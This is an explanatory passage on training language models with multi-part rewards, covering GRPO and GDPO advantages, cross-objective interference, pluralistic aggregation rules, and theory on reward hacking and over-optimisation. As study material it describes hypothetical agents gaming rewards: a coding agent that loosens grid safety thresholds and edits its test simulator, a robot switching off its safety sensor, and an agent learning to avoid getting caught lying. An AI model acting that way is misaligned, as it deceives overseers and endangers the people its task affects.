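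Choices between guaranteed outcomes show which outcome people prefer, but not by how much. The theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern suggests that choices between lotteries could provide this missing information. For example, developers could ask whether people would rather have a model that refuses every request of some kind, or one that answers 999 in 1,000 of them well and causes a specified harm in the remaining case. People find such small probabilities hard to judge, so their answers would give only a rough weight for harm, but even that would rule out rewards under which a disaster in one case out of ten is acceptable.

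## What happens when a language model is trained on several terms at once?

Even when people endorse the weights on the terms, what a model learns also depends on the training algorithm. The algorithm turns the scores of many answers into changes to the model's parameters. In doing so, it can lose differences between the terms, and progress on one term can undo progress on another.

### How adding the terms first loses information

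A common algorithm for this step is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt. Each answer's advantage is the distance of its reward from the group's average, measured in standard deviations:

$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The update makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely. A larger advantage has a larger effect.

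When a reward has several terms, developers usually add them up and apply the formula to the total. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, showed what this discards. Suppose that each of two terms is 0 or 1 and that the group contains two answers. The right-hand column gives the advantages under their own method, GDPO:

| Total rewards of the two answers | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
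|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| Equal totals | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

Under GRPO, an answer that succeeds on both terms is reinforced no more strongly than one that succeeds on a single term, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap between rewards. GDPO applies the formula to each term separately, then adds the results, with optional weights. Finally, it rescales the sums across the whole batch of prompts so that adding terms does not make the updates larger.

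With only two answers per prompt, GRPO still updates the model in the right direction, and only the relative size of the updates across prompts is wrong. Larger groups lose more information. In *BalCapRLa*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) trained models to caption images, with reward terms for correctness, coverage and language quality. They prove that if the terms are added first, an answer's advantage depends only on its total reward, given the other answers in the group.

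Whether this is a fault depends on what the designer wants. If the weighted sum expresses the designer's priorities, answers with equal totals should get equal advantages. GDPO in effect changes the weights from prompt to prompt. Suppose four answers have reward vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0). GRPO gives the first three an advantage of 0.5 each. GDPO gives 0.63 to the answer that succeeded on the first term and 0.37 to each of the two that succeeded on the second, because success on the first term was rarer. This helps a model learn hard terms, but it can also magnify noise. If every answer has a safety score between 0.90 and 0.91, GDPO scales up these tiny differences until they count as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer.

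GDPO also fails to make some distinctions that Liu and colleagues say it makes. In their example, two answers succeed only on the first term and a third succeeds only on the second. They write that GDPO would give these answers non-zero advantages, but with equal weights it gives all three an advantage of zero, as GRPO does, because the two normalised terms cancel.

### What GDPO achieved

Liu and colleagues trained three models on competition mathematics, with one term for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens (word fragments). The table shows results on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, as percentages of answers:

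| Model | Correct: before | Correct: GRPO | Correct: GDPO | Too long: before | Too long: GRPO | Too long: GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8 | 23.1 | 29.4 | 91.5 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4 | 50.2 | 53.1 | 85.6 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7 | 54.6 | 56.9 | 71.3 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

Across these models and five sets of mathematics problems, GDPO produced fewer overlong answers than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate in ten, less accurate in four and equally accurate in one. But on AIME, every model was less accurate after training with either method than before, so neither method met the criterion that training make no term worse.

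A seemingly simpler remedy is to leave out the division by the standard deviation, so that totals of 0 and 2 give advantages of −1 and 1, and totals of 0 and 1 give −0.5 and 0.5. The researchers tested this on a task in which a small model had to call software tools correctly and in a required format. The model never produced the correct format without the division, while over five runs GRPO averaged 76.3% correct formatting and GDPO 80.7%.

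The mathematics experiments also showed that weights express priorities poorly when one term is much easier than another. With equal weights, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B reached an almost perfect length score within about 100 steps, while its accuracy fell. For the 7B model, cutting the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how many answers were too long, but cutting it to 0.25 had a clear effect.

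Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. Under the plain sum, a short wrong answer scores 1, the same as a long correct one. Under the conditional rule, the short wrong answer scores 0, the long correct one still scores 1, and a short correct one scores 2. With this rule and GDPO, the 7B model answered 57.7% of the AIME questions correctly, more than before training, although 12.3% of its answers were too long. Reducing the weight on length now steadily increased the number of long answers, as a designer would expect.

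A protected term, such as safety, should be the condition that other terms depend on. If a model earned credit for safety only when its answer was correct, training would not reward it for making its wrong answers safe.

### When one term improves at another's expense

An algorithm that preserves every difference between terms can still make the model perform worse on some terms. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) calls this cross-objective interference and derives a test for when it will happen.

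Let $s(y)$ be the combined score of an answer $y$ and $p(y)$ the probability that the model gives this answer. In an idealised update with step size η, the new probability is

$$p_{\text{new}}(y) = \frac{p(y)\,e^{\eta s(y)}}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\eta s}\right]}$$

When η is small, this multiplies the probability of each answer by about $1 + \eta(s(y) - \mathbb{E}[s])$. Answers with above-average scores become more likely, in proportion to their lead. The average of any single term $r_m$ therefore changes by

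$$\eta\,\text{Cov}(r_m, s) + O(\eta^2)$$

The covariance between term $m$ and the combined score is positive if the model's higher-scoring answers also tend to be better on term $m$, and negative if they tend to be worse. For small training steps, the term improves in the first case and declines in the second. With many prompts, the covariance is the average over prompts, so a term can improve overall while getting worse on some of them.

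Suppose a model has two possible answers to a question, and the reward puts a weight of 0.4 on accuracy and 0.6 on conciseness:

| Answer | Probability | Accuracy | Conciseness | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but long | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Wrong but short | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |

The correct answer is better by 1 on accuracy but worse by 0.2 on the combined score. With two answers, the covariance is the product of the two probabilities and the two gaps:

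$$0.5 \times 0.5 \times 1 \times (-0.2) = -0.05$$

With a step size of 0.1, one update lowers accuracy from 50% to about 49.5%. After 100 updates, accuracy has fallen to 12%, while the average combined score has risen from 0.50 to 0.58. The covariance has shrunk to about −0.02 because the model now rarely gives the correct answer. A covariance close to zero can therefore mean that most of the loss in accuracy has already happened.

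For a weighted sum with weights $\lambda_j$, the covariance splits into parts:

$$\text{Cov}(r_m, s) = \sum_j \lambda_j\,\text{Cov}(r_m, r_j)$$

One of these parts, the term's own variance multiplied by its own weight, always helps the term increase. For a term that is either 0 or 1, the variance is 0.25 when the model succeeds half the time but only about 0.02 when it succeeds 2% of the time. A hard term's own weight therefore does little to raise it, and a slight conflict with an easier term can make it decline. The covariances also change with the model's answers, so a term may improve early in training and decline later.

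The formula describes an update that adjusts the answer probabilities for each prompt independently. In a real network, learning from one prompt also affects the answers to others. Lu and Jiang extend the result to more realistic updates, including the clipped ones that GRPO uses, but only under extra conditions. For example, clipping must not remove too much of the update.

### Interference in practice

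To see how common interference is, Lu and Jiang trained three small Qwen models on Math500, a set of mathematics problems, with terms for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. They used simple rules to score each term as 0 or 1, and compared seven existing ways of combining the terms, including a plain weighted sum, Lagrange multipliers and the Tchebycheff function.

All seven produced interference on some models. On one Qwen2.5 model, the plain weighted sum soon made answers shorter and clearer but less accurate, while the multiplier method kept accuracy high but neglected the other terms. Qwen3-1.7B-Base, by contrast, improved on all three terms under the same training procedure. The researchers report these results as curves over training, without a table of final scores, so the size of the differences is hard to judge.

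They also checked whether the terms pulled the network's parameters in opposite directions, the usual explanation for such failures, and found that the directions were mostly either slightly aligned or nearly unrelated. This is puzzling, because a weighted sum of directions that never oppose each other should not harm any term if the steps are small. Part of the explanation may be that the covariance law measures directions by changes in the probabilities of answers rather than in the parameters. Noise could also matter when the directions are almost unrelated.

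Lu and Jiang offer a separate theory of why some models are harmed more. Training may stall if the model gives too little probability to the best answer, if the combined score hardly separates that answer from the rest, or if the contributions of different tokens cancel out. These explanations are plausible, but the theorem does little to support them. It guarantees convergence only when a certain constant is positive, but it also assumes that no token ever has a probability above $1-\varepsilon$. This assumption makes a complete answer so improbable that the constant, as they define it, is negative for every model.

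Their remedy, covariance targeted weight adaptation, adjusts the weights during training. After each update, the algorithm measures how each term varies with the advantages and keeps a running average $\bar{c}_m$. If the average falls below a target $c_m^*$, the term's weight goes up:

$$\lambda_m \leftarrow \lambda_m \exp\left(\eta_\lambda \max(0,\; c_m^* - \bar{c}_m)\right)$$

The step size was 0.05, so a shortfall of 0.2 raised a weight by about 1% per update. The targets were 0.15 for accuracy and 0.08 for each of the other terms. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the weight on accuracy grew much faster than the other two, and all three covariances stayed positive. Accuracy on this model stayed higher than with any other method, and conciseness was competitive. On the other two models, accuracy ended slightly below that of the multiplier method, but conciseness and clarity were better.

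The method takes little computation because it needs no separate gradient for each term. But the designer has to choose targets instead of weights, and setting a higher target for accuracy still means judging that accuracy matters more. The covariance is zero on any prompt where all the answers get the same score for a term, so once a model almost always succeeds on that term, the average covariance can fall below the target and the weight will keep rising although nothing is wrong.

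### Keeping several policies

Each of these methods produces one policy with one set of trade-offs. Multi-policy learning instead prepares a set of policies for different weights, like the coverage sets described earlier. As an example, *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent, built by Harland and colleagues in 2023, that watches a person's reaction after each action. If the person seems displeased, the agent apologises, updates its estimate of what the person wants and switches to a policy that fits better.

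Training a separate language model for every possible trade-off would be far too expensive. If weights change in steps of 0.1, there are 11 ways to divide them between two terms and 92,378 ways to divide them among ten. Ramé and colleagues proposed a shortcut in *Rewarded soups* (2023). They started from one pre-trained model, fine-tuned a separate copy for each term, and then averaged the copies' parameters:

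$$\theta = \sum_k \lambda_k \theta_k$$

Developers then need only ten fine-tuned copies for ten terms, and a user can change the weights $\lambda_k$ without more training. But averaging the parameters of two networks does not necessarily average their behaviour, so developers have to test the mixtures they plan to offer.

A more recent method combines the models' predictions instead. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, object that GDPO still merges the terms before each update, so that conflicting terms compete within it. They train one positive policy for each term and a single negative policy that learns from answers that fail on any term. To choose the next token, the program combines the scores that these policies give to each candidate:

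$$z = \sum_k \alpha_k z_k^+ - \gamma z^-, \qquad \sum_k \alpha_k - \gamma = 1$$

Adding scores in this way multiplies probabilities, so one policy can nearly rule out a token by giving it a very low probability. For example, a helpfulness policy and a safety policy could have equal weights, with no negative policy and only two tokens to choose from. If the helpfulness policy gives the first token a probability of 90% and the safety policy gives it 1%, the combined probability is 23%. Tossing a coin to decide which policy to follow would give 45.5%.

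The paper's title overstates the contrast with mixing rewards. The paper's derivation shows that the ideal combined policy maximises a weighted sum of the rewards, minus a penalty for failing on any of them and another for moving away from a reference model. This equivalence holds for whole answers, and choosing tokens one at a time only approximates it. The policies also share one network and differ only in a short learned prefix. Every positive policy updates the shared network, so the terms can still interfere with each other there.

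The method nevertheless beat GRPO and GDPO on most measures. The largest gain came from DeepSeek-R1-1.5B on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The share of answers that were both correct and properly formatted rose to 28.4%, compared with 9.6% for the best alternative. Most of this gain came from formatting, which improved from 27.7% to 81.3%, while accuracy rose only from 30.8% to 33.0%. Guessing among the four options would give 25% accuracy.

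For Qwen2.5-1.5B, Liang and colleagues report an overall lead of 8.0 points, but their GPQA average does not match the three scores it summarises. With the correct average, the lead is about 2.6 points. For Qwen2.5-3B, the lead is 0.6 points.

The comparison may also be flawed. Liang and colleagues' formula for GDPO does the final rescaling within each group of answers instead of across the batch. This would turn advantages of −1.41 and 1.41 back into −0.71 and 0.71, erasing the distinction that GDPO was designed to keep. If their experiments followed this formula, the results understate how well GDPO works.

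There is more direct evidence that users can adjust the trade-off after training. In a tool-use test with three terms, the researchers gave one positive policy a weight of 0.55 and the other two 0.25 each. Whichever term had the largest weight did best on its own measure. The drawback is that memory use and computation grow with the number of policies.

### Terms that stand for people

A term can also represent a group of people instead of a quality of the answer. Suppose 80% of raters belong to a majority who prefer answer X to answer Y nine times out of ten, and 20% belong to a minority who prefer Y nine times out of ten. If developers pool the judgements, X wins

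$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 74\%$$

of the comparisons. A single reward model fitted to these data predicts that anyone will choose X 74% of the time. That is 16 percentage points too low for the majority and 64 points too high for the minority. More data would not help. A single reward gives one probability for each pair of answers, and whatever that probability is, its errors for the two groups must add up to at least 80 points.

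Chakraborty and colleagues prove a general impossibility result of this kind in *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024). To address it, they learn a separate reward for each group and train the language model to maximise the expected reward of the worst-off group. This applies the maximin rule from earlier to people.

*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* argues for using multi-objective methods in pluralistic alignment, which aims to make AI systems serve people whose values differ. It describes two less extreme rules for combining the scores of different groups of people. The generalised Gini function sorts the groups from worst off to best off and gives the worst off the most weight. Nash social welfare multiplies the groups' scores together and takes a root.

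Take the policies A, B and C again, but let their returns of (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) now be the benefits to the majority and the minority:

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the population (80% and 20%) | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Maximin | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Generalised Gini, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Nash social welfare | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The population average selects A, which does nothing for the minority, and the other three rules select B. Nash social welfare also has the advantage that changing the units of one group's benefits does not change the ranking. But all three rules need a meaningful zero for each group, which comparisons alone cannot supply. If the minority's reward model scored everything 10 points higher, the returns would be (10, 10), (4, 14) and (0, 20). All three rules would then select A, although nobody's preferences had changed.

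Another approach treats training as a repeated game whose payoffs are vectors. In *An Analog of the Minimax Theorem for Vector Payoffs* (1956), David Blackwell proved that a player can steer the average payoff towards a target set, whatever the opponent does, if two conditions hold. The set must be convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. For any straight boundary with the whole set on one side, the player must also have a way of choosing actions that keeps the expected payoff on that side. The distance between the average payoff and the set then shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds.

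Paxton (2026), in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*, sees the same structure in MaxMin-RLHF but warns that the guarantee does not carry over to real language models. Blackwell's player can compute exact best responses, whereas developers train a neural network using approximate estimates of value, and the set of best trade-offs between people's preferences may not be convex. Paxton adds that widely used training systems do not work this way. Even where the theorem applies, it covers only the average payoff, so it has the same weakness as a floor on an average.

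In a fuller version of pluralistic alignment, the terms measure values such as safety or creativity, each person has a separate rule for trading them off, and a further rule combines the results across people. In 2024, *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* reported no known system that did all this. Most multi-objective algorithms were efficient only with a few terms, typically two to four, whereas using one term per person could require thousands. The most promising dataset recorded how much each participant cared about each value, but it was entirely in English and came from online workers.

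### Who may set the weights?

This question matters in practice because adjustable weights allow a company to let each user choose the trade-off. That seems reasonable for tone or length, but it is riskier for safety, since the people harmed may not be the ones choosing the weights. The method of Liang and colleagues does not prevent a user from setting the weight on safety to zero.

A company could require a minimum weight on safety, but this would not guarantee any minimum level of safety. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models an agent that chooses between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. With fixed weights, the agent becomes almost certain to break the rule as the task becomes more valuable, even in situations where people never reward that choice. Whoever sets the size of the task reward therefore has as much influence as whoever sets the weights.

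Brennan and colleagues also consider an agent that learns the trade-off from how often its environment rewards each choice. With enough experience, it adopts the trade-offs that people reward, so nobody has to specify weights. But this gives control to whoever designs the environment, and later training that rewards only the task can reverse what the agent has learned. A fixed prohibition avoids that problem, but experience can't correct it if it is mistaken.

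The people affected could choose a policy by consultation or vote. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* notes that this takes time and is subject to the known limitations of voting systems. In the example above, a simple majority vote would select A, the policy that gives the minority nothing. Protecting the minority would require a guaranteed minimum that the majority cannot vote away, and someone would need the authority to set it.

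## Do separate terms prevent reward hacking?

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward in ways its designers did not intend. One argument for a reward vector is that each term limits excess in the others. For example, an agent that drives recklessly to arrive early loses reward on the safety term. This works for harms that some term measures accurately, but it is much less clear what protection remains when the list of terms is incomplete, or when the terms or the trade-offs between them are slightly wrong.

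### When a valued feature is missing

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who values several features of the world and an agent whose reward includes only some of them. The person always prefers more of each feature, but the features draw on shared resources, so beyond some point more of one means less of another.

Suppose an agent schedules the staff of a hospital. People care equally about treatment ($a$), safety checks ($b$) and staff rest ($c$), so the true value is $a+b+c$. Treatment and checks both take time away from rest, and each extra unit takes more than the last:

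$$c = 10 - \frac{a^2+b^2}{10}$$

The reward has one term for treatment and one for checks, but none for rest. This is what happens as the agent gets better at raising it:

| Treatment | Safety checks | Staff rest | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| 10 | 10 | −10 | 20 | 10 |
| 15 | 15 | −35 | 30 | −5 |
| 20 | 20 | −70 | 40 | −30 |

Rewarding both treatment and checks keeps the agent from dropping either one. With rest at 5, an agent that dropped the checks could reach only about 7.1 on treatment, while an even split earns 10 in total. But the agent can still raise both terms by cutting staff rest. Maximin would not prevent this, because the agent can spend the time taken from rest on both terms. Caps of 5 on each term would remove any reason to go past the best row of the table, but caps of 15 would allow a true value of −5. To choose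 the right caps, the designer has to know what rest is worth, which the reward leaves out.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the agent's optimisation settles on a final state, every feature omitted from the reward ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the agent could lower an omitted feature further and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded one. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua point out that this kind of failure doesn't require deliberate deception.

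A feature can reach its minimum without causing a disaster. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the true value eventually falls below any given level if two conditions hold. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and some omitted feature must be able to fall far enough. If staff rest could not drop below 0, the hospital agent would stop at about 7.1 on each term, and the true value would be 14.1, still above the initial 10. The theorem also doesn't cover how soon the harm begins, and an agent too weak to get past the second row of the table would do only good.

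### Changing the reward while the agent works

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer several remedies. One is to make the agent hold constant every feature omitted from the reward, so that any gain in reward is a real gain. In the first row of the table, this would leave the hospital agent with no time for treatment or checks, because rest uses all of it. But if the hospital began with 7 on treatment, 1 on checks and 5 on rest, the agent could change treatment and checks to 5 each and raise the true value from 13 to 15. They acknowledge that it is difficult to hold constant a large set of features that nobody has listed.

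Another remedy is to revise the reward at regular intervals. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a feature's sensitivity as the value added by a small increase in it, divided by the resources that increase uses. In the hospital, the sensitivity of treatment is $5/a$ and that of rest is 1. Rewarding treatment therefore helps until $a$ reaches 5, when people should change the reward or stop the agent. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that rewarding the most sensitive features improves the true value near the current state, provided the agent wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. If the agent might waste resources, the best worst-case policy is to switch it off immediately.

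Combining the two remedies gives the strongest result. At each revision, people reward only the most and least sensitive features, the agent holds the others constant, and the process converges to the best possible state. But the least sensitive feature may be one the original reward omitted, so people have to be able to measure it once they notice that it matters. The agent must also let them change its reward, so corrigibility remains a problem.

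### When no term is missing

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines what can go wrong when a proxy, or stand-in for the true reward, includes every feature people value but trades them off differently. The paper calls a proxy η-catastrophic if enough optimisation always brings the true value down to η or below. If the set of possible outcomes is bounded, such a proxy exists exactly when some Pareto-optimal outcome is worth η or less to people. This is because every Pareto-optimal outcome is the best one under some reward that increases in every term.

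One example is a restaurant agent with accurate measures of meals served and customer satisfaction. Its reward can increase with both measures and still be highest when the agent serves as many meals as possible and satisfaction is at its lowest.

A reward with the right terms but the wrong weights can lead an agent to choose the policy people like least. For example, policies A, B and C might have task and safety returns of (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). If people value the task twice as much as safety, the policies are worth 20, 12 and 10 to them. A reward that reverses the weights scores them 10, 12 and 20, so the agent picks C. If a fourth policy earned (0, 0), C would no longer be the worst. In general, the worst possible result requires an outcome that neither dominates any other nor is dominated itself, and Cross and colleagues say such cases are not very natural.

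Cross and colleagues extend Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem to rewards that omit nothing, but their result is weaker. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give conditions under which every incomplete proxy eventually does harm. Cross and colleagues show only that at least one complete proxy does, and they don't estimate how likely training is to produce it.

A further result about measurement errors is that, if people regard no state as perfect, one misjudged state is always enough to make a catastrophic proxy possible. For example, suppose a railway junction has four possible settings, one of which makes two trains crash. A proxy that is right about the other three but rates the crash highest is 75% accurate and still catastrophic. A junction with 20 two-way switches has more than a million settings, and an accuracy test would have to rule out even a single error among them.

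The more states people regard as perfect, the more errors in a proxy they can tolerate. If 30 of 100 states are perfect and the rest vary in value, a catastrophic proxy must misvalue at least 31, because it has to undervalue all 30 perfect states and overvalue a bad one. This gives some support to goals that many different outcomes can fully satisfy.

Adding a term can also make a reward function worse. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses reward functions that reward a means to a goal as well as the goal itself. Suppose reaching the goal earns 100, but the agent then needs about 100 steps to reach it again, for an average of 1 per step. To encourage progress, the designer adds 5 for every step in which the agent holds a resource it needs for the goal. The agent can now earn 5 per step by holding the resource forever, so it never pursues the goal. In the paper's own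 example, the reward for the means is also a twentieth of the reward for the goal.

### How much a safe reward would have to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. One term of its reward counts outages, and another checks whether the code passes simulated tests of performance and risk. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when sensor readings cross a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. The tests might have caught this, but the agent edits the simulator so that the code still passes. The agent scores very well on both terms while the danger of a catastrophic blackout grows. The designer could patch either trick after discovering it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

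They make this precise by asking how much information about people's preferences a safe reward must contain. They assume that the reward is fixed and depends only on outcomes, and that the agent is capable enough to find the policy that maximises it. The number of bits must then be at least

$$\frac{1}{p}\left[V\log_2\frac{V}{v} + (1-V)\log_2\frac{1-V}{1-v}\right]$$

where $V$ is the lowest acceptable value and $v$ is roughly the value that results from optimising an arbitrary reward. $p$ measures how attainable outcomes are: it is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one specified outcome, averaged over environments. The bracket grows with the difficulty of identifying a safe outcome. The factor $1/p$ appears because most safe outcomes will turn out to be impossible in the agent's actual environment, so the reward has to identify many alternatives.

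With $V = 0.5$, $v = 0.01$ and $p$ equal to one in a billion, the bound is about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes, which is a manageable amount of data. Marklund and colleagues get a prohibitive amount because they suppose that a single outcome might take terabytes to specify, which would make $v$ extremely small in this formula. The theorem is sound, but how much it matters in practice depends on how rare acceptable outcomes are, which is hard to measure.

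The theorem also assumes that knowing how people judge one outcome reveals nothing about how they judge any other. A second version lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not at all between groups. Real preferences are more connected than either version assumes, so the true requirement could be lower.

The bound applies to the whole reward, however many terms it has. Splitting a reward helps here only if the separate terms carry information that a single score would lose, as separate judgements of helpfulness and harm can.

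Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designer can supply, some reward improves on an uninformed agent's results if the agent optimises it weakly enough. This requires only that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. Cross and colleagues also favour limiting optimisation, and suggest quantilizers, which choose from a top fraction of the available actions instead of always taking the best one. The hospital agent would also have done best by stopping early, though it could not have told from its reward when to stop.

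### What a term-by-term check can guarantee

The results so far concern what happens after a great deal of optimisation. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether any improvement in a proxy could make things worse. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the returns of a policy π under two reward functions. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

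$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

If $J_1$ is the proxy and $J_2$ the true reward, switching from π to π′ improves the score but makes the result worse.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A reward for the attic and the bedroom is not hackable if the robot cleans each room completely or not at all, because each extra rewarded room adds 1 and neglecting the kitchen loses at most 1.

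This safety disappears once the robot can randomise. Suppose it switches from always cleaning only the kitchen to cleaning the attic 10% of the time and the kitchen 50% of the time. Its reward rises from 0 to 0.1, while the true value falls from 1 to 0.6.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent can use any randomised policy, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if the two rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The same is true if only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered. For a finite set of policies, other unhackable pairs always exist, provided at least two of the policies behave differently.

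The theorem implies that no single term can safely stand in for the whole reward. Task success or measured safety can rise while true value falls, unless that term already ranks policies in the same order as the true reward.

Checking all the terms together is more informative. If the agent can randomise freely, the rule that no term may fall is guaranteed to keep the true return from falling if and only if the true reward is a weighted sum of the terms with no negative weights. This follows from Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities, because returns are linear in visit frequencies. The designer does not need to know the weights, which is an advantage over a single total. But the terms have to cover everything that matters. A robot with separate scores for the attic and the bedroom could pass the check while neglecting the kitchen.

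The check is also strict enough to rule out some improvements. If the hospital had a term for rest, the rule would forbid the move from the first row of the table to the second, even though that move raises the true value from 10 to 15.

Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict. It counts a pair of reward functions as hackable even if training would never find the policies that reveal the conflict. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan instead compare the optimised policy with a base policy, such as typical human driving. They define hacking as occurring when a proxy correlates with the true reward under the base policy, but optimising it leads to a lower true return than the base policy earns. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and notes that it is less strict.

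In the hospital example, with the first row as the base, hacking in this sense starts only once treatment and checks both pass 10. At 8 each, the true value is 13.2, which is below the peak of 15 but above the base, so the definition does not count it as hacking. The definition covers agents that do more harm than good, but not agents that have only gone past the best point.

### How far to push each term

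Researchers have also looked for the point in language model training where a reward model's score keeps rising but the answers stop improving. Training past this point is called over-optimisation. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the usual way to study it, which Gao and colleagues introduced. Researchers use a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and train smaller reward models on its preferences. They then train a language model on a smaller model's scores and check the results against the gold model. Gao and colleagues found that over-optimisation persisted, though larger reward models and more data reduced it.

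In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) report what they describe as the first study of over-optimisation in rewards made of several models. For each component, they looked for the score beyond which it stops being a useful guide to quality. They found that these scores depend strongly on how the components correlate.

A simple case shows why. Suppose extra details and extra caveats both improve an answer, but also make it longer. With $x$ details and $y$ caveats, its quality is

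$$x + y - \frac{(x+y)^2}{20}$$

Quality peaks at 10 details if there are no caveats, but at 5 of each if training adds one caveat for every detail. A designer who measured the limit for details without caveats and then trained on both terms would set the limit twice as high as it should be.

Moskovitz and colleagues used constrained reinforcement learning to stop each component from going past its useful range. Lagrange multipliers reduce a component's influence as it approaches its limit. The team also developed a way to find the limits and train towards them in a single run.

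*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later applied the idea to a single learned reward model. The method first maximises the reward without constraint and compares the results with a gold model to find the reward level beyond which the gold model's score falls. A constrained version then brings the reward to that level while staying as close as possible to the original language model. The target works like a well-chosen cap, and like any cap it depends on an independent measure of quality, in this case the gold model.

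Rubrics do not eliminate reward hacking. Lan trained a language model with a small grader, and the model scored much lower with a larger one. The model may have learned to exploit the small grader, but the small grader may also have been more generous. Comparing both graders' scores before and after training would help distinguish these explanations.

### Disabling a term

Smith and colleagues worried that an agent might delete one of its own values. Whether the agent would gain from this depends on what it maximises, as with reward tampering.

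Suppose a delivery robot gets a reward of 10 for a dangerous shortcut and 7 for a safe route. A sensor detects danger and subtracts 6, which leaves 4 for the shortcut. With the sensor off, the shortcut would give the full 10, so a robot that maximises its recorded reward will switch the sensor off if it can. A robot that judges plans by its present values won't do this, because the shortcut is just as dangerous with the sensor off.

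That is a good reply for an agent that already cares about safety, but it does not show that training will produce such an agent. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earned the recorded reward. If the robot happens to switch off the sensor during training, the algorithm receives a reward of 10 and makes that behaviour more likely.

Designers can reduce an agent's incentive to disable a term by treating a missing reading as the worst possible score and by computing the reward on a system the agent cannot reach. Giving a bonus for safety instead of a penalty for danger also removes the incentive to delete the term, but it creates an incentive to fake the readings. Skalse and colleagues regard tampering with the reward signal as a special case of reward hacking, and note that a reward could in principle prohibit all tampering if the state records its effects.

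Adding another term to detect tampering may not prevent reward hacking, because that term can be wrong too. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) raises the same concern about automated oversight, where a defence may game its own objective or the model it oversees may game the defence.

### What the agent comes to want

These arguments all assume that the agent maximises its reward. Alex Turner disputed this in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022). He argued that reward shapes how an agent thinks during training but does not necessarily become its goal. The agent that ran past the coin and the one that hoarded keys, described earlier, both learned goals that differed from their rewards.

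Someone may refuse an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, even though taking it would be pleasurable. Some people with an opioid addiction take naltrexone, which blocks the effects of opioids, and so deliberately switch off one of their own sources of reward. An artificial agent could similarly switch off its safety term if it had learned other goals that further training would threaten.

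This objection applies to the pessimistic theorems as much as to the hopes for reward vectors. An agent with a loose collection of habits may never push its reward to the extremes where those theorems apply. Marklund and colleagues accept that developers usually stop training early and then freeze the model, so it isn't explicitly optimising anything when people use it. They think further research is needed on whether such a model still behaves as if it were pursuing an objective.

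The gap between rewards and goals is a particular problem for terms such as honesty, because a penalty for lying in practice punishes only the lies that somebody detects. An agent could learn not to lie, or it could learn not to get caught, and only the second goal fits the reward in every case. The more closely training fits the agent to the reward, the more it favours that second goal. If training stops early, the agent's goal may depend on what it happened to learn first.

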